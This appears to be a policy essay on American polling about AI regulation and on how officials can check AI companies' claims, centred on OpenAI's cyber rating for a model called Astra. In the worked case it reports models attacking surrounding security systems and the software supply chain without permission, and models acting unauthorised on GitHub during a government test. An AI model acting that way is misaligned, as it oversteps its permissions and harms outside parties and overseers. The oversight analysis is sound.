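Elected officials can use public opinion as a guide to those values, and several pollsters asked Americans about AI in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered regulation. So did Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), which reported a University of Southern California survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about safety standards and trust in AI companies' leaders. CBS News (2026), polling with YouGov, asked what the companies were trying to do. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked who should regulate AI in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

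| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, June–July (±3.48 points) | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 2,980 Americans, October | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | Too little 76% |
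| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September (±3.5 points) | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| CBS News | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 May (±2.7 points) | Are AI companies encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power"? | Yes 78%, no 22% |
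| Navigator Research | Americans, October | Which three of these would you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none 17% |

Most Americans distrust the executives but share their fears. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac interviewed people about two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown and about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't tell from the poll whether the executives or the events had worried them.

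Independent experts, the public's favourite choice of regulator, are also unelected. Navigator's respondents may have cared more about having a reliable regulator than an elected one, or they may have wanted experts to check the models and elected officials to make the rules.

Poll results depend a lot on how the question is asked. In another poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), but only 33% of Navigator's respondents put a new federal agency among their three choices. Many people will approve of an agency when a pollster describes one but prefer something else when they see a list of options.

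People who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust the government. In the survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin reported, 71% didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. That question was about data centres, so the answers might differ for AI safety.

Support for regulation crosses party lines. Among Republicans, 58% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, which puts most of them at odds with Trump's approach. But that answer doesn't show which rules they want. When Annenberg asked in February and March who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure. People can prefer federal leadership without wanting Congress to override state laws, so companies that want preemption can't cite the 52% as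 support.

AI is still a fairly low priority for most voters. Navigator found in October that 21% put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

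## How can a government use what companies know without being steered by them?

Officials who distrust AI executives still need facts that only the executives' companies hold. They can use those facts more safely if they have legal powers to check what companies tell them and a routine for weighing it.

### Seven steps for weighing a statement

1. Decide what kind of statement it is. Most speeches mix forecasts, warnings, reports and proposals, and each needs a different check.
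2. Ask what the speaker gains if officials believe it, and what the speaker loses.
3. Request the data behind it, including the results of tests that went badly.
4. Compare it with what the company says where a false statement could bring a penalty, such as in a filing for investors.
5. Have someone the company doesn't control test it.
6. Hear from people who would gain if the statement were wrong.
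7. Write down how the statement affected the decision, and whether the decision would have been the same without it.

The quickest steps come first, and an official can finish the first two in an afternoon. An independent test may take months, so a small decision that is easy to reverse may not need all seven steps. The last step is the easiest to skip. Outsiders needed a records request to learn that the European Commission's forecast about human reasoning came partly from AI executives. With a note in the file, von der Leyen's own staff would have known this before she gave the speech.

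### A worked case: OpenAI's claim about Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its new model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own safety policy. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company couldn't rule this out.

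A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Outsiders can check what OpenAI reported about Astra's abilities. But in the same announcement, OpenAI also offered two reassurances. It said that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release, and that Astra was its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to stay within the limits people set for it. Even if OpenAI's facts are right, the government should decide how much risk is acceptable.

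#### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI had already filed confidential paperwork for a share sale, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. A model with dangerous abilities sounds like a powerful product. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best models.

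The rating also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits would block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI therefore had reasons both to claim the rating and to avoid it. Its interest in the two reassurances was much simpler, because it couldn't easily sell a Critical model without them.

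#### The data and the punishable version

Some of OpenAI's evidence was specific. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on the second test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but the text of the announcement gives no success rates. An official should ask for those rates and the number of attempts.

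Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could tell an official whether the flaws were real. Their confirmation would be strong evidence, because few developers like to admit that their product has a serious flaw.

OpenAI had published no prospectus that investors could check for a more careful version of the claim. But it repeated the rating on launch day in its *Safety overview* (2026) and in Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic AI risks, including unsupervised cyberattacks, so the repetition adds a little credibility, though the ban covers the original announcement too. OpenAI (2026) logs dated changes to the card and added new results for some alignment tests in September, so an official who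 read the card on launch day would need to read it again.

#### The independent tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it left none in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

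| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve wins in twelve attempts is strong evidence about this network, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would win all twelve only about 5% of the time. But every run was on the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about other networks.

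Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. No security team was watching for intruders. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the test resembled an attack by someone who already had a foothold. AISI still concluded that the results supported the Critical rating. They bear on OpenAI's second criterion, the new attack on a protected target.

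The security company Irregular tested models on something closer to the first criterion, finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class. That is a big improvement, though people could still disagree about whether Astra could break into "many" protected systems.

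AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its test, so the results don't show whether those safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. If each attempt independently had the same chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including software that monitors conversations, so an official would need test results for the whole system.

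The evidence on alignment is conflicting. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attacked, without permission, the software supply chain (the outside code that programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results could be correct, because the situations were different, but together they make "most aligned" too broad a description of Astra.

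#### Opposed interests and the record

Anthropic has a reason to look for weaknesses in a rival's claim to have surpassed it. Companies that defend networks lost access to some of Astra's abilities, so they have a reason to argue that OpenAI exaggerated the danger or restricted Astra too much. Firms that sell security products are less useful as critics, because they also profit from fear of hacking.

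By December an official could have recorded the following:

| Part of the claim | Evidence beyond OpenAI's word | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can carry out a new attack on a protected network | AISI's test | Rely on it, at least for an attacker with a foothold |
| Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many real systems | Irregular's test; software maintainers could confirm more | Partly supported |
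| The safeguards make release safe enough | None in AISI's Zero Energy test | Ask for a test with the safeguards on |
| Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model | AISI's simulations point the other way | Don't rely on it |

The official should add what the government did as a result. An entry might read, "We advised hospitals to install security updates faster, and would have done so anyway after the Hugging Face break-in." That advice was low-stakes enough to give on 1 September on OpenAI's word alone. Deciding whether Astra should go on sale was harder, because AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after the release.

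### Laws that require reports and punish false ones

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the EU's AI Act now require frontier developers to tell governments about their models, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will do so from January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
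| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same ban | Fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

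Both state laws also require large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Governments otherwise know least about models that a company hasn't released. The EU's law goes further in one respect by letting the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it.

Companies that publish documents under the state laws may black out trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing knows the original exists.

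The definition of an incident in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is a serious weakness. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, or if the theft leads to catastrophic harm. A company might not have to report that a foreign spy had copied its weights. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified either, since nobody was hurt, unless it met a separate test for models that deceive their own developer. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

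A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. The public also learns little from the state reports. DLA Piper (2025) explains that California will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027. New York will start in 2028.

#### When punishment discourages candour

If a company can be fined for a false statement about catastrophic risk, its lawyers may advise staff not to discuss the subject. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes this objection and warns that silence in interviews and posts would be safer for the company. If staff followed that advice, officials would lose some of the frankest warnings, and the companies that already say least would be unaffected.

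Two features of the law reduce the problem. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should protect most honest forecasts. It also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, so they can't avoid the subject completely. But they can still fill those summaries with language too vague to prove false.

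As a partial answer, an AI law could reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own mistake, and keep the heaviest fines for concealment. In American aviation, pilots who break a rule by accident can similarly report it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA will usually not penalise them for it. NASA runs the scheme because, unlike the FAA, it doesn't punish pilots. An AI company would have to lose its protection if it repeated the mistake. Otherwise it could report a dangerous practice every month and carry on with it.

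### Documents written for investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main risks in yearly filings called 10-Ks. A false or incomplete filing can lead to lawsuits, fines or criminal charges, so one might expect companies to be franker in 10-Ks than in speeches.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though many of the descriptions were generic. It also cites earlier studies of climate and cybersecurity filings, in which companies often played down risks until regulators demanded more.

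British companies often mention AI risk in their annual reports without giving much detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify passages from 9,821 reports. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so in a way the researchers considered substantive. The paper's invented example of an empty passage is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business." A substantive one might say that the company had set aside £5 million to make three named systems comply with the law by a certain date. Only seven reports in the collection disclosed that AI had caused harm. The model's finer judgements were less reliable than its basic ones, so 4.3% is a rough figure, but it is still far below 41.2%.

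*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond filings to other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged that it might pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned the danger of racing to release AI at the expense of safety, a danger that Amodei and Altman discuss publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because neither was publicly listed when the researchers selected the companies.

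Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before its November 2026 share sale, so officials can now compare its executives' speeches with a document that carries legal liability. Buyers can sue a company over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. American law also gives forecasts in a first share sale less protection than forecasts in later filings.

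If Amodei says that Anthropic gave up revenue for safety, an official can look for the loss in the prospectus's accounts. The prospectus's warning that AI might cause a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because investors sue over risks a company left out, not ones it listed unnecessarily, so lawyers list almost everything. Securities law also protects investors rather than the public, so a company may not have to disclose a harm to strangers that would cost it nothing.

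Saeri and colleagues recommend asking every company about a standard set of AI risks and the precautions that address each one, with additional questions for its industry. Standard questions would make omissions easier to notice. Compulsory reporting can also change what companies do. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions are much easier to measure than AI risk.

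### Testimony, document demands and whistleblowers

Lying to Congress is a crime, but the tobacco executives avoided prosecution because most of them had testified about what they believed. A committee learns more by asking about facts and dates than by asking for opinions. Instead of "Is your model safe?", it can ask "On what date did your staff first see the model attack an outside system?" and check the answer against documents. The committee should request those documents before the hearing so that members can use them when they question the witness.

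The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, can compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. In 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies to explain their partnerships with one another. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. With a subpoena, the FTC can obtain internal messages that executives would be unlikely to volunteer. But it usually keeps what it collects confidential, so other agencies and the public may wait years to learn from it. The FTC is also looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may not act on a model that endangers the public if the company has been honest with its customers.

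Employees can tell officials which documents to ask for. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to stop such reports. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The need for such a law was clear by 2024, when OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which departing staff could have lost their shares for criticising the company.

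California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on more general employment law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Even with good protection, an employee may see only part of what happened or have a grudge against a manager, and nobody will see a problem to report if everyone in the laboratory shares the same mistaken confidence in a model.

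### Government testing institutes

A government with its own testers can check a claim without deciding whom to believe. The UK has invested heavily in such testing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (UK government, 2025) describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

AISI's tests go out of date quickly. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can't use a test that every new model passes to tell which models are more dangerous, so it has to keep building harder ones.

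Testing can also cause accidents, and AISI, like the developers, has had one to disclose. During a routine cyber evaluation, models acted without permission on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their safeguards, which it describes as common practice. It told GitHub, published an account, and had tightened its security by October.

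AISI also depends on the companies it tests. It needs early access to models, and it needs versions without safeguards to measure what the models can do. A developer that disliked a report could give the institute less time with its next model. In principle, the EU avoids this problem because the Commission can demand access. Other governments could pass similar laws, ideally with a minimum testing period, because a right of access that begins the day before release is of little use.

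### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see a finished model for a few days. The six METR staff working inside Anthropic, and the evaluators from four organisations at OpenAI, can also see how their host company trains its models and what its employees say about them. They are therefore well placed to notice internal warnings like those that Boeing's staff never passed on to the FAA.

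The companies set the terms of these evaluations, however. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its evaluators' reports and ask for a delay. Some redactions are necessary, because a report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers. But a company could also use redactions to hide an embarrassing fact, and readers can't tell why something was removed. A law could fix much of this by requiring evaluators to send the full report to a regulator when they send it to the company.

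Unlike the government examiners who work inside large banks, METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and the company can ask them to leave, so their access is least secure when they find something serious. Working beside the same people every day may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. American bank regulators move their lead examiners to a different bank every few years for this reason, and AI evaluators could rotate between developers too. That would be harder than in banking because so few people can do the work and each developer would worry that evaluators might carry its secrets to the next.

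### Protecting the government's own judgement

A regulator needs staff who can understand what companies send it. Ordinary US federal salaries stop at just under $200,000 a year, while a frontier developer may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Congress has already let the SEC and the bank regulators pay more than the usual scale. A hundred AI specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.05% of the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Higher pay wouldn't stop those specialists from seeing problems as their former colleagues at AI companies do, so an agency should also hire people from fields such as accident investigation or public health.

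A government can also easily get rid of its own experts. Congress closed its technology advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995 to save money. Legislators who have lost their own experts are more likely to rely on a company's.

A public register of meetings would let outsiders see who has talked to officials and how often. It should include meetings with chief executives, who seldom have to register as lobbyists. It should also include any draft text that a company supplies, so that people can compare it with the final rule. However, a conversation at a dinner or a summit may never appear in the register.

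Waiting periods reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer. For a year after leaving the government, senior American bank examiners can't take a job at a bank they recently oversaw. In AI, much of what a former official knew about unreleased models would be out of date after a year. Some of the best candidates might refuse a government job if it meant a year without work in their field afterward, but the government could pay them during the wait.

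Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious safeguard in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They would give a public interest group the power to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in its negotiations with the industry, and to sue or prosecute as the regulator can. An agency that was too lenient would then face a well-informed critic in those negotiations. If companies captured the group, a rival group could compete to replace it.

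In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Schwarcz studies programmes that give consumers paid or official representatives in American insurance regulation. He concludes that they can influence decisions, depending on how governments design the programmes.

Applying this to AI raises two difficulties. Showing a campaign group the details of how a model helps to make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so its representatives would need security clearance and couldn't tell their members everything. The government would also have to choose a group, but some AI organisations take money from developers or their investors, and others want to stop frontier development altogether. It could appoint one advocate for safety and another for consumers and small firms, and require both to publish their funding.

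An advocate who depends on a yearly budget may hesitate to criticise the politicians who set it. Under New York's RAISE Act, large frontier developers must each pay a share of the cost of the state's AI office from 2027, and those that don't are barred from operating frontier models in the state. The same levy could fund an advocate whose budget neither the companies nor the governor could easily cut.
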